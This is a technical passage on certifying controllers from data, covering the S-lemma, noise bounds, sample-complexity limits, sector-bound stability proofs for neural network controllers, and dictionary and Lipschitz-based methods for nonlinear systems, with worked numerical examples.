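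Yakubovich's classical S-lemma answers this for ordinary quadratic functions f and g. Suppose g is positive somewhere. Then f is nonnegative wherever g is nonnegative if and only if some number α ≥ 0 makes f − αg nonnegative everywhere. Such an α is sufficient because f ≥ αg ≥ 0 wherever g is nonnegative. The lemma's contribution is the converse, that such an α exists whenever the implication is true.

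In the opening example, a is in the consistent set if g(a) = 0.01 − (a − 1.2)² is nonnegative, and u = −0.4x stabilises the environment if f(a) = 1 − (a − 0.4)² is positive. With α = 9,

f(a) = 9g(a) + 8(a − 1.3)² + 0.19

so f is at least 0.19 on the whole consistent set. The single number 9 replaces a separate check for every a between 1.1 and 1.3. Under a noise bound of 0.4, the set would include a = 1.6, where f is negative, and no α would work.

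van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi extended the lemma to unknown matrices. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the noise inequality with a coefficient matrix N, which the engineer computes from the record and the noise bound.
2. Write the Lyapunov inequality with a coefficient matrix M, which contains the unknown P and K.
3. Replace the implication by the condition that M − αN is at least βI in its top-left block and at least zero elsewhere (as a single matrix inequality), for some α ≥ 0 and β > 0.
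4. Remove the products of K and P by substituting L = KP and rewriting the condition as a larger matrix that is linear in P, L, α and β.

The result is a linear matrix inequality. If standard software finds a solution, K = LP⁻¹ is a certified gain. The inequality's size depends on the number of states and inputs but not on the length of the record. For a simulated fighter aircraft with six states and two inputs, a version that also optimises performance has 56 unknowns, while earlier methods would need at least 4,500 for the same 750 samples.

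The conversion loses nothing if at least one environment strictly satisfies the noise bound, which the engineer can check by counting the positive eigenvalues of N. Then, if the software correctly reports that no solution exists, no linear gain has a common P for the whole consistent set. Without this condition, the method may miss a controller, but any controller it finds is still valid. Earlier methods could miss controllers more easily. In the three-transition example, the noise condition De Persis and Tesi derived in 2019 yields no controller, although u = −1.5x works.

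Even when the lemma is exact, the same Lyapunov function has to work for every environment in the set. A gain might stabilise all of them and still fail this test because each needs its own Lyapunov function.

### Total energy or a limit at each instant?

An engineer is more likely to know a limit on the noise at each instant, such as the strongest gust of wind, than a limit on its total energy. Many methods convert the first limit into the second. If the noise w(t) satisfies |w(t)|² ≤ ε at every step, its total energy over T steps is at most Tε.

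Converting a limit on each disturbance into a limit on total energy loses information. If each of 100 disturbances is at most 0.1, their total energy (the sum of their squares) is at most 1. But an energy limit of 1 also allows a single disturbance of size 1, which is ten times as large as any that can occur.

More data can then increase the uncertainty. Bisoffi, De Persis and Tesi (2021), in *Trade-offs in learning controllers from noisy data*, show this for an environment with one state, where a and b are both 0.5 and ε is 1. After two transitions, the consistent set is a disc of radius 1 around the real values. The third transition starts at zero with zero input, so it gives no information about a or b, but it raises the energy limit from 2 to 3, and the radius grows to about 1.22. With a limit at each instant, a new transition only adds a constraint, so the consistent set can never grow.

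When Bisoffi and colleagues continued this example with random inputs and disturbances, the energy-based set was more than 30 times larger than the instantaneous set after about 200 transitions. In an environment with three states, two inputs and ε = 0.1, it was about 100 times larger after 100 transitions. The true ratios are higher, because the exact size of the instantaneous set is impractical to compute and Bisoffi and colleagues used the size of an ellipsoid that contains it.

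The choice also affects whether the engineer finds a controller. In the three-state environment, the energy-based method found none once ε exceeded about 0.7, no matter how long the record was. The instantaneous method could find one under larger disturbances if it had more data.

A drawback of limiting the noise at each instant is that the S-lemma no longer applies exactly, because the consistent set now comes from T quadratic inequalities instead of one. Bisoffi and colleagues give each transition its own multiplier α. The resulting condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may fail to find a controller that exists. It still succeeds whenever the energy-based method does, since setting all the multipliers equal recovers the energy-based solution. Computing time grows linearly with the length of the record, which Bisoffi and colleagues consider a minor drawback except for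 extremely large data sets. An engineer who knows a limit at each instant therefore has little reason to convert it to an energy bound.

Sensor errors are harder to handle than disturbances. If a sensor reads x(t) + v(t) instead of x(t), the apparent disturbance in the scalar example is w(t) + v(t+1) − av(t). This depends on the unknown a, so a bound on v is not enough to bound the apparent disturbance. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) therefore assumes an upper bound on how strongly the real A amplifies the errors, which means the engineer has to know something about A before using the data to narrow it down. *Controller synthesis for input-state data with measurement errors* (2024) derives linear matrix inequalities for both instantaneous and energy bounds on sensor errors, and again warns against converting instantaneous bounds into energy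 bounds.

### Can the data check the noise bound?

In the fighter aircraft example, van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi designed controllers from the same 750 noisy samples under two noise bounds. Tightening the bound by about 10% reduced the effect of disturbances on the aircraft, measured by a quadratic cost, from 3.579 to 2.706. With a perfect model, the best possible value is 1. Since the data were the same, the improvement came entirely from assuming a tighter bound. The researchers could verify that both bounds were true because they had generated the noise themselves, but an engineer with a real aircraft could not.

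Data can show that a noise bound is wrong. Suppose a is 1.6 in the opening example, and after the disturbance of −0.4, a second transition follows with zero input and no disturbance. The state goes from 1.2 to 1.92. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the first transition requires a to be between 1.1 and 1.3, but the second requires it to be between about 1.52 and 1.68. No value of a fits both, so the consistent set is empty. If the environment is linear, as assumed, the bound of 0.1 must be wrong.

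The engineer might now raise the bound until the two intervals overlap. They first overlap at a bound of about 0.22, where only values of a close to 1.42 fit the data. The controller u = −0.5x stabilises all of them, but not the real environment, whose state would grow by 10% at each step. The smallest bound that fits the data is only a lower limit on the size of the noise.

Sometimes the data cannot refute a false bound. If the second disturbance had also been −0.4, the state would have gone to 1.52, which is compatible with |w| ≤ 0.1 and a between about 1.18 and 1.3. The engineer would again have certified u = −0.4x. It would be even worse if an unnoticed cable pulled the system back during the experiment with w = −0.4x. Every transition would then fit a = 1.2 with no noise, and even an arbitrarily long record would not reveal the error. When someone removed the cable, a would be 1.6. Deliberate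 changes to the record can go undetected in the same way.

### Modelling noise statistically

Random disturbances tend to cancel out, but worst-case bounds don't account for this. Suppose the engineer records 100 transitions with zero input, resetting the scalar environment to x = 1 before each one. If the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the average next state is within about 0.01 of a with 95% confidence. An energy bound based on the same limit of 0.1 would still leave an uncertainty of about ±0.08 after a million transitions.

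The narrower interval relies on the disturbances averaging zero. If they average −0.4 instead, more data shrink the interval around 1.2 even though a is 1.6, making the engineer more confident in the wrong value. Other statistical methods have similar weaknesses. Schoellig and colleagues note that Bayesian linear regression, which starts from an assumed probability distribution over the coefficients, becomes overconfident if the assumed form of the dynamics is wrong.

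Statistical assumptions can make a proof possible where worst-case analysis fails. In *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, Lavaei (2025) designs barrier certificates for environments with polynomial dynamics and unknown coefficients. The method assumes upper bounds on the mean and covariance of the noise instead of a limit on its size. The engineer repeats an experiment many times with the same starting state and inputs, so that the runs differ only in their noise. A concentration inequality then limits how far the average squared noise in these runs is likely to be from its expected value.

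In a simulated spacecraft with three states, each component of the disturbance was at most 0.15, so its square was at most 0.0225. Robust analysis with this value found no controller. Under a uniform distribution, the average square is 0.0075, which Lavaei raised to 0.0175 to allow for sampling error. Using 0.0175, Lavaei designed a controller from 1,283 runs of eight steps each. The certificate guarantees at least a 93% probability that the spacecraft stays safe for 20 steps, with about 96% confidence in the data behind it. More runs would increase the confidence, but disturbances after deployment could still make the spacecraft unsafe, so Lavaei prefers robust analysis when it finds a controller.

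Repeating the experiment also gives the engineer some evidence about the noise, since the spread of the outcomes reveals its variance. Repetition does not reveal a disturbance that is the same every time. In the scalar example, a constant push of −0.4 would take the state from 1 to 1.2 in every run. The engineer could detect this push by starting from x = 0, because the state would move to −0.4 without any input. That test would not detect the cable, which exerts no pull at x = 0.

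### Some linear environments need exponentially more data

Even if the statistical assumptions are correct, a realistic amount of data may not be enough. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) prove that for some families of linear environments, the number of samples needed to find a stabilising controller grows exponentially with the number of states.

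Their example is a chain of n states. The input enters at one end, and each state passes only a fraction μ of its value to the next. The last state does not return to zero by itself, and the controller can influence it only through its neighbour. The engineer does not know whether the neighbour pushes it up or down. The two cases require feedback gains of opposite sign on the last state, so no single controller works for both, and the engineer has to find out which case holds. But a unit input has shrunk to μⁿ⁻¹ by the time it reaches the neighbour, and random noise on the last state masks its effect.

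For noise of variance 1, any method that fails with probability at most δ needs at least

N ≥ (1/2σ²) (1/μ)²ⁿ⁻² ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ))

samples in the worst case, where σ² limits the average power of the inputs. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and a 5% failure probability, this is about 240 samples for five states and 250,000 for ten. Without noise, 11 suitable transitions identify any linear environment with ten states and one input. Stronger inputs reduce the number of samples, but *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) shows that for such chains their energy would have to grow exponentially instead.

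In this example, noise disturbs only the last state, so most of the chain moves only when the engineer applies an input. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether the problem would disappear if noise disturbed every state, which would also excite the whole chain. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved that it does not. The paper constructs two environments that differ in one coefficient, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of states, yet no linear gain stabilises both. For one choice of parameters with ten states, the difference is only 0.002. The coefficient is easy to estimate to a fixed accuracy, but the accuracy needed to choose a safe controller increases with every additional state.

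These are worst cases, and many environments with a large number of states are much easier. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the amount of data needed. If the links between states are not too weak, this bound grows exponentially only with the number of steps an input needs to influence every state. Adding actuators along the chain reduces that number, so a much shorter record may be enough.

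## How is a neural network controller certified on an unknown linear environment?

The linear controllers above had the form u = Kx, so an engineer could check them by computing A + BK. This check doesn't apply to a neural network because it is nonlinear. High accuracy doesn't guarantee stability either. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) describes networks that are accurate on test data but fail to stabilise the system, even from starting states near the target.

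Here the engineer knows the network's weights, and only the environment x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) is unknown. For example, a developer may train a robot's controller in a simulator and then install it on a machine that nobody has modelled accurately. Shah and Cortés (2025) point out in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* that most research on neural networks in feedback loops concerns linear environments.

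### Sector bounds

A feedforward network passes the state through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum v of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to get its output w. A common choice is w = tanh(v), an S-shaped curve that is close to v for small v and levels off at −1 and 1. Apart from the activation functions and constant offsets, the network is linear.

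Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, developed a proof for known environments that encloses each activation function between two lines. A function lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αv and βv, or equivalently if

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint on v and w. The function tanh satisfies it for every v with α = 0 and β = 1.

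These global bounds are often too loose. One example is the environment x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with a single-neuron controller, u = −tanh(x). The lower line, w = 0, corresponds to a controller that does nothing. The state would then grow by 20% at each step, so a proof that allows for this line must fail. No global proof could succeed here anyway, because the controller's output never exceeds 1 in size, and the state grows without limit from any start beyond about 5.

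A local sector bound holds only while v stays in a chosen interval. For v between −2 and 2, tanh(v) lies between 0.48v and v. The controller then multiplies the state by a factor between 0.2 and 0.72, so the state converges to zero from any start in this interval. Yin and colleagues note that a narrower interval gives tighter bounds, but the proof covers fewer starting states. In a network with several layers, the engineer chooses intervals for the first layer and uses them to calculate the input ranges for each later layer.

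### From sector bounds to a matrix inequality

Assume that the network's output is zero at the target state x = 0, and for simplicity that it has no offsets. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. For a network with N neurons, Yin and colleagues look for a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative multipliers λ₁, …, λ_N such that

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

whenever x and w are not both zero. Here x⁺ is the next state, and w lists the outputs of all neurons. While the neurons stay within their intervals, every term in the sum is zero or positive, so V must fall. The S-lemma rests on the same idea, but here each neuron has its own multiplier.

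The neuron inputs v and the control input u are linear functions of x and w, so the left-hand side is quadratic in x and w, with coefficients that depend linearly on P and the multipliers. The condition is therefore a linear matrix inequality. In the one-neuron example, V = x² and λ = 2 satisfy it, because

(1.2x − w)² − x² = −2(w − 0.48x)(x − w) − (w − 0.28x)² − 0.4416x².

V therefore falls by at least 0.44x² at each step from any state between −2 and 2.

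A second set of inequalities keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the region where the local sector bounds hold. Because V decreases along trajectories in the ellipsoid, the ellipsoid is invariant and lies within the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target.

The unknown matrices A and B appear in the inequality only through the next state x⁺. If the record meets the rank condition for identification, some vector g satisfies x = Xg and u = Ug, and the next state is X⁺g, as in the evaluation of linear controllers. *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) uses this substitution to remove A and B from the inequality without making it larger. Without noise, this avoids the step of identifying A and B but doesn't reduce the data needed, since the same record would also identify them.

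### What the sector bounds leave out

If the software finds no solution, the controller may still be stable, because the sector bounds treat each neuron separately even though all the neurons respond to the same state. Suppose the engineer rewrites the one-neuron controller as u = −3tanh(x) + 2tanh(x). Its outputs are unchanged, but the proof must now cover the case where the first neuron follows its lower line while the second follows its upper line. This shrinks the largest interval it can certify from almost ±5 to about ±1.1.

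Additional constraints recover some of this loss. In a car example, Yin and colleagues added constraints on the slope of tanh, which link a neuron's outputs at successive steps. The determinant of P⁻¹ rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶, so the volume of the certified region almost doubled. The added constraints also make the matrix inequality larger and slower to solve.

### Certifying a car's steering

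*Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses noise-free data to certify stability and safety for the same kind of car. The state consists of the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the road, and the rates at which both change. The input is the steering angle. Wang and colleagues randomly perturbed parameters such as speed and tyre stiffness, so the car no longer matched the model used in training.

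With four state components and one input, the rank condition requires at least five transitions. The stability test found no solution with fewer than five. With five or more, it gave almost the same solution for any record length, and that solution matched the result for a known model.

The safety test checks whether the car stays within 2 m of the lane centre for a given number of steps. The car starts at most 0.1 m from the centre, with a sideways speed of at most 0.1 m/s and a heading error of at most 3 degrees. At each step, the test calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the car could have reached. The resulting upper bounds on the distance from the centre are about 0.10 m after one step, 1.13 m after two and 2.44 m after three, so safety is proved for only two steps.

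At 0.02 seconds per step, as in the original example, two steps last 0.04 seconds. The third limit is a poor guide to the car's motion, because the car would need an average sideways speed above 30 m/s to cross the 2 m line within three steps. Overestimates accumulate because each calculation starts from the previous outer limit. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues propose an invariance test that calculates only one step ahead. They prove that the test is valid but report no experiment with it. The ellipsoid from a stability proof could serve the same purpose if it contained all the starting states and lay within the lane limits.

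Wang and colleagues also applied the stability test to a nonlinear pendulum with a 128-neuron controller, using five transitions recorded near the target position. Such data are nearly linear, but the theorem requires exactly linear data, and the proof doesn't account for the difference. The pendulum was also an easy case because, in the equations as printed, the target angle of 3.14 radians is the hanging position, where friction would bring the pendulum to rest without a controller.

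### Certifying a pendulum from three transitions

Zhang, Coulson and Xu used a pendulum balanced upright as a test case, which falls over without control. Its controller, which Yin and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, has two layers of 32 neurons with tanh activation functions. The motor's torque is limited to 0.7 N·m. Because the system has two state components and one input, three transitions are enough to meet the rank condition.

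| Data | Area of the certified region |
|---|---|
| No noise | 1.7601 |
| Noise with total energy below 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4165 |

For noisy data, Zhang and colleagues add a multiplier for the noise bound, so that one inequality covers every environment in the consistent set. The bound in this experiment limits any single disturbance to about 0.0007 radians in the tilt, or 0.0007 radians per second in its rate of change. An unexpected torque of 0.0013 N·m, only 0.2% of the motor's maximum, would reach this limit if it lasted one step of 0.02 seconds. Allowing for even this little noise reduced the certified area by a fifth.

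The certified region is also small. Without noise, it covers about 3% of the range of states that Zhang and colleagues consider, which has an area of 60 and includes tilts of up to 2.5 radians. With noise, it covers 2.4%. The sector bounds are one reason. Another is that the motor, at its torque limit, cannot hold the simulated pendulum still at tilts beyond about 0.95 radians, so no controller could stabilise the whole range.

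Zhang and colleagues made the simulated pendulum linear by replacing the sine of the angle in the gravity term with the angle itself. At 0.73 radians, this overstates gravity's pull by about 9%. Yin and colleagues kept the sine and used an additional sector bound to cover the difference, but they knew the pendulum's equations. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the sensors measure tilt and tilt rate exactly, since their noise bound covers disturbances to the motion but not measurement errors.

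The three transitions are too few to test whether the environment is linear or whether the noise bound holds. Both theorems use exactly n + m transitions, and for any such record that meets the rank condition, there is a noiseless linear environment that fits it exactly. The record would therefore look consistent with both assumptions even if the pendulum were strongly nonlinear or the disturbances were a thousand times larger than assumed. Zhang and colleagues list relaxing the fixed data length as future work, which would make it possible to test these assumptions with longer records and narrow the consistent set.

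### Can the network's own runs supply the data?

A neural network's logs can meet the rank condition because the network is nonlinear, whereas logs made under one fixed linear controller never do. In the one-neuron example, the controller starts at x = 1 and applies the input −0.76, which moves the state to 0.44, where it applies −0.41. The ratio of input to state changes from −0.76 to −0.94, so these two transitions identify both coefficients of the environment.

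Close to the target, however, tanh is almost a straight line. In a run starting at 0.1, the ratio of input to state changes only from −0.997 to −0.9999. The rank condition still holds in exact arithmetic, but a disturbance of 0.001 in the second transition would change the estimated effect of the input from 1 to about −14. A controller that works well keeps the state near the target, so its routine logs will often have this problem.

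Zhang and colleagues used closed-loop data in their simulation, but they warn that such data may not satisfy the rank condition. Whether the data satisfy it depends on the environment, the network and the starting state.

### Training a network to pass the test

If a network fails the test, the engineer can change its weights. The matrix inequality then becomes much harder to solve, because it contains products of the unknown weights and the unknown certificate. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Stable Neural Feedback Loop Design*, deal with this by alternating between two steps:

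1. Keep the certificate fixed and train the network to imitate an expert controller, with a penalty for mismatch between the weights and the certificate.
2. Keep the weights fixed and solve the matrix inequality for a new certificate, again with a penalty for mismatch.

Xiong and colleagues trained steering controllers with two layers of 10 neurons. Giving imitation ten times as much weight reduced the average imitation error from 0.128 to 0.071, but the certified region became much smaller. Their method had a lower imitation error than one that knew the car's equations (0.128 against 0.150) and a slightly larger certified region in 7 of 10 runs. They suggest that working directly from data may lead to better controllers. The difference more likely comes from how the two algorithms search for a solution, because the noise-free data determine the car's equations exactly, so both methods had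 the same information.

Xiong and colleagues also adjusted an existing network that failed to stabilise the car. This took 0.692 seconds, while training a new one took more than 30 minutes on average. In both cases the algorithm stops once the mismatch between weights and certificate is small, but the theorem requires it to be zero, so an engineer should rerun the stability test with the final weights.

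Another option is to learn a model of the environment first. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) does this, and its guarantee covers the learned model but not necessarily the real environment. The controller did stabilise the real environment in the experiment, but this was not part of the proof.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train the controller together with a second network that serves as the Lyapunov function everywhere except close to the target. They do not use sector bounds. Their method covers environments built from a known list of functions, with linear environments as the simplest case. As in the work of Wooding and colleagues, a solver searches the state space for violations, and any it finds are used in further training.

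The solver doesn't work near the target, where the Lyapunov function and its rate of change both approach zero. Hu and colleagues therefore separately prove stability in a small ball around the target by treating the system as nearly linear and using a quadratic Lyapunov function. This proof requires an upper limit on the curvature of the dynamics inside the ball. They estimate that limit as the largest value found at a dense sample of states, but the curvature could be higher between samples. The final certificate is a complete proof only if the engineer replaces this estimate with a proven limit.

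### Large networks and hidden weights

The matrix inequality has n + N rows without noise and 3n + N rows with noise, where n is the number of state components and N the number of neurons. Zhang and colleagues note that the network usually determines the computing resources needed, because it has far more neurons than the environment has state components. For a network with a million neurons, storing the matrix alone would take about 8 terabytes in standard double precision. Methods that exploit missing connections between neurons can reduce the resources needed.

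Larger networks can also make the bounds looser. Suppose a neuron has 10 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1, with weights of size 0.32. Its weighted sum is at most 0.32, and the lower line for tanh has a slope of 0.97. If the neuron instead has 1,000 such inputs and the weights are scaled down to 0.032, as is common in wider layers, the maximum rises to 3.2 and the slope drops to about 0.31. The bounds have to cover the case where all 1,000 inputs reach their extremes together, even if no state of the environment produces this.

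These proofs are also limited to feedforward networks whose only nonlinear parts are activation functions that each take a single number. Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply activations by one another, and sector bounds for individual neurons do not describe these products.

An engineer without access to the weights cannot calculate the intervals or write down the inequality. Querying the controller at many states is not enough, because its output could change sharply between those states, like the function with a hump in the first section. The engineer would need to assume a limit on how fast the output can change, or use a certificate that treats the whole loop, including the controller, as the unknown system.

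## What replaces linearity when the environment is nonlinear?

In a linear environment, an engineer can predict an unrecorded transition by adding up recorded ones. This fails in a nonlinear environment. If x(t+1) = x(t)², for example, the state 1 leads to 1 and the state 2 leads to 4, but their sum, 3, leads to 9 instead of 5. The engineer therefore needs another assumption to predict transitions from unrecorded states. Three are common: a list of functions that contains the true dynamics, a limit on how steep the dynamics can be, and a limit on a more abstract measure of their complexity, which Gaussian process methods use.

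### A list of functions that contains the true dynamics

Many nonlinear equations are linear in their unknown coefficients. Gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its tilt, so an engineer who knows this only has to find the constant of proportionality. The general form is

x(t+1) = A z(x(t)) + B u(t)

where A and B are unknown and z(x) is a known list of N functions, usually called a dictionary. For a polynomial of degree 2 in two state components, the dictionary is x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².

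*Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) extends the data matrices to this case. It replaces X with a matrix Z, whose columns hold the values of all N functions at the recorded states, so that X⁺ = AZ + BU. If Z has rank N, which requires at least N transitions, some matrix G satisfies ZG = I. Under the controller u = UG z(x), the environment follows x(t+1) = X⁺G z(x(t)), by the same argument as for linear controllers.

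For example, suppose an environment with one state component follows x(t+1) = x + x² + u, but the engineer knows only that the next state is a linear combination of x, x² and u. In the record, the input −1.5 took the state from 1 to 0.5, and the input −0.5 then took it to 0.25. The columns of Z are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.25). Solving for G gives the controller u = −0.5x − x² and the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x. Two transitions cannot determine three coefficients, but every environment that fits both the record and the dictionary has this same closed loop under the controller.

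The controller in this example cancels the x² term and leaves a linear closed loop. Wooding and Lavaei require such a cancellation in general so that they can use a quadratic barrier certificate and linear matrix inequalities. The cancellation is easiest when the input acts directly on each state component that has a nonlinear term.

One of their examples is a car with three state components and a separate input for each. They used 50 transitions and seven functions, including the sine and cosine of the heading and two irrelevant squares. They found no barrier certificate that never rises, but they found one that may rise in a single step as long as it does not rise over two steps. However, the sine and cosine terms don't cancel in the controller as printed, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

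### Sum-of-squares programming

If nonlinear terms remain in the closed loop, the engineer has to prove that a polynomial is nonnegative at every state in some region. Sum-of-squares programming does this by rewriting the polynomial as a sum of squares, which is never negative.

Suppose a different controller leaves x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.5x² in the example above. With V = x², the decrease in V over one step is

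V(x) − V(x(t+1)) = 0.5x²(1 − x²) + 0.25x²(1 − x)².

Both terms are nonnegative for x between −1 and 1, because the second is a square and the first is a square multiplied by 1 − x². V therefore never rises in this region, so no trajectory that starts there can leave. Outside the region the state can grow. For example, the state 2 leads to 3.

Software can search for such an expression. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals v(x)ᵀSv(x), where v(x) is a list of monomials and the matrix S has no negative eigenvalues, so finding S means solving another linear matrix inequality. The method can miss a valid certificate because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

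*Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints* (Ashoori, Aminzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to find a barrier certificate and a controller from one noisy trajectory. It assumes a limit on the disturbance at each instant, so every transition gives one quadratic inequality on the unknown coefficients. Each inequality gets its own multiplier, as in Bisoffi and colleagues' method for linear environments, but here the multipliers can be polynomials in the state.

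The certificate also has to cover disturbances after deployment. Ashoori and colleagues require that

B(x(t+1)) < λB(x(t)) + δ

for some λ between 0 and 1, where δ accounts for the disturbance. Let γ be the lowest value that B may take in the unsafe set. If δ is at most (1 − λ)γ and B is below γ now, then at the next step B is below λγ + (1 − λ)γ = γ. The state therefore stays safe indefinitely, even if the disturbances never stop.

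The experiments also tested how much data an approximate physical model can replace. The last column of this table covers the case where the engineer has a rough estimate of every coefficient and an upper bound on the total error.

| Simulated environment | Functions in the dictionary | Transitions needed without the approximate model | Transitions needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system (a standard model of chaos) | 9 | 13 | 2 |
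| Rotating spacecraft | 9 | 31 | 15 |
| Spacecraft with added cubic terms | 19 | 35 | 13 |

The Lorenz system has 30 unknown coefficients, including those for the input, and two transitions provide only six equations. Most of the information behind that certificate therefore comes from the approximate model. The Lorenz results also call for some caution because the listed noise bound is 0.001, while the simulated disturbances reached 0.004 in each component. The two spacecraft examples don't have this mismatch.

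Ashoori and colleagues call the approach without the approximate model "purely data-driven", but note that it still relies on an assumed dictionary. A longer dictionary is less likely to omit a term, but it needs more data. With three state components, there are 9 monomials up to degree 2 and 19 up to degree 3. With ten components, there are 285 up to degree 3, and the rank condition requires at least one transition for each monomial.

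### What happens if the dictionary omits a term?

Suppose the real environment in the one-state example also contains the term x(x − 0.5)(x − 1). This term is zero at both recorded states, so the record is the same as before, and the engineer certifies the same controller. The closed loop is really

x(t+1) = 0.5x + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1).

The certificate guarantees that the state halves at every step, but the state goes from 2 to 4 and then to 44. From any negative starting state, however close to zero, it moves further from zero at every step.

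A third transition might have revealed the error. From 0.25, the certified model predicts 0.125, but the real environment moves to about 0.172. But if the engineer had allowed for disturbances of up to 0.05, this difference would have looked like noise. Adding x³ to the dictionary would solve the problem here, but only because the missing term happens to be cubic.

Researchers usually defend the dictionary by saying that physics supplies it. In *Data-Driven Dynamic Controller Synthesis for Discrete-Time General Nonlinear Systems*, Samari and Lavaei (2025) argue that engineers often know the form of electrical and mechanical equations even when they don't know the parameters. Their method also allows the input to enter the dynamics nonlinearly by treating the input as an extra state component. This lets the certificate enforce limits on the motor as well, but the guarantee covers only a finite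 number of steps.

This defence is convincing for a spacecraft turning in empty space, where the equations of rotation contain only a few products of angular velocities. It is weaker for a robot arm with worn gears, partly because dry friction changes abruptly when the arm reverses direction, and no polynomial reproduces such a jump exactly.

The engineer can test some structural assumptions directly. Ashoori and colleagues assume that the state stays at zero when there is no input or disturbance, and they suggest checking this by starting the system at zero and watching whether the state drifts. No comparable experiment can show that a dictionary is complete over the whole region.

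### Koopman embeddings

Some nonlinear environments become linear when the engineer adds suitable functions of the state as new state components. Consider

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂ + x₁²

and let x₃ = x₁². Then x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂ + x₃ and x₃(t+1) = 0.81x₃, so the three components together follow a linear equation. This is a Koopman embedding, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. With such an embedding, the engineer can apply the methods for linear environments to a nonlinear one.

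A Koopman embedding has to express the next value of every function in its own list, whereas a dictionary only has to express the next state. For x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.5x², the next value of x² contains x⁴, and the next value of x⁴ contains x⁸, so no finite list of powers is complete. The engineer has to cut the list off and assume a limit on the resulting error, which plays the same role in the proof as a noise bound.

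### A known Lipschitz constant

An engineer who can't list the functions may still know a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how steep the dynamics can be.

Let q(x) be the change in a barrier certificate over one step from x, so that the certificate is valid if q is never positive. A Lipschitz constant L for q follows from those of the environment, the controller and the certificate. The engineer measures q at a grid of points that leaves no state further than ε from the nearest one. If q is at most −m at every grid point, then at any other state x with nearest grid point xᵢ,

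q(x) ≤ q(xᵢ) + L|x − xᵢ| ≤ −m + Lε.

The condition holds everywhere if the margin m is at least Lε. Finitely many measurements are then enough to prove it for infinitely many states, without assuming anything about the form of the equations.

Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, apply this to an inverted pendulum. They train a neural network controller and a neural network barrier certificate together, and include the margin condition in the training. They also enforce Lipschitz constraints on both networks during training, so they only have to assume the environment's Lipschitz constants.

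In the experiment, L is 4.2, ε is 0.00016 and the margin is 0.0007637. The product Lε is 0.000672, which is below the margin, so the condition holds. With the listed constants, the formula for L gives 4.64 rather than 4.2, but the condition still holds because the product rises only to 0.000742.

A margin cannot exist at an equilibrium, because neither the state nor the barrier certificate's value changes there. Anand and Zamani suggest excluding a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the data. This is harmless if the certificate's value there is low enough that a single step cannot take the state across the barrier, but the engineer has to check that separately.

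### The number of samples

With 20 grid points per state component, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of components, from 400 for two to 64 million for six. At 50 transitions per second, collecting 64 million samples would take about 15 days, not counting the time needed to bring the system to each starting state.

Twenty points per component can also be far too few. The spacing that Anand and Zamani use corresponds to a grid of about 48 million points for a pendulum with only two state components. They also need the next state from each grid point under the controller they are training, and that controller changes during training. Collecting these states is practical in a simulator but not on a real machine.

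A uniform grid often uses more samples than necessary. If q is −0.1 at a sampled point and L is 4.2, that sample covers every state within 0.024. The engineer can therefore sample sparsely where the margin is large and densely where it is small. *Data-Driven Constrained Control* (Kashani, 2025) bases deterministic guarantees on Lipschitz continuity and computes some safe sets with active learning, which uses earlier results to choose new samples. This can greatly reduce the number of samples, but the worst case remains exponential.

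A correct dictionary greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Wooding and Lavaei compare their method with an earlier one that used random samples and a Lipschitz constant, and needed about 60,000 samples for an environment with two state components. With a dictionary, their method needs a trajectory of only three steps or slightly more. However, their barrier certificate has to be quadratic, while the earlier method allows any form.

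### Why the data can't supply the constant

The slopes between recorded points give only a lower limit on the constant, as in the pendulum example with the hidden hump. Anand and Zamani suggest estimating unknown constants by fitting an extreme-value distribution to sampled slopes. The fit extrapolates beyond the steepest sampled slope, but it assumes that the sample is informative about the steepest part of the function. If that part occupies 0.1% of the range, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. In six dimensions, a bump a tenth of the range wide in every direction fills only a millionth of the volume, and 1,000 samples miss it 99.9% of the time.

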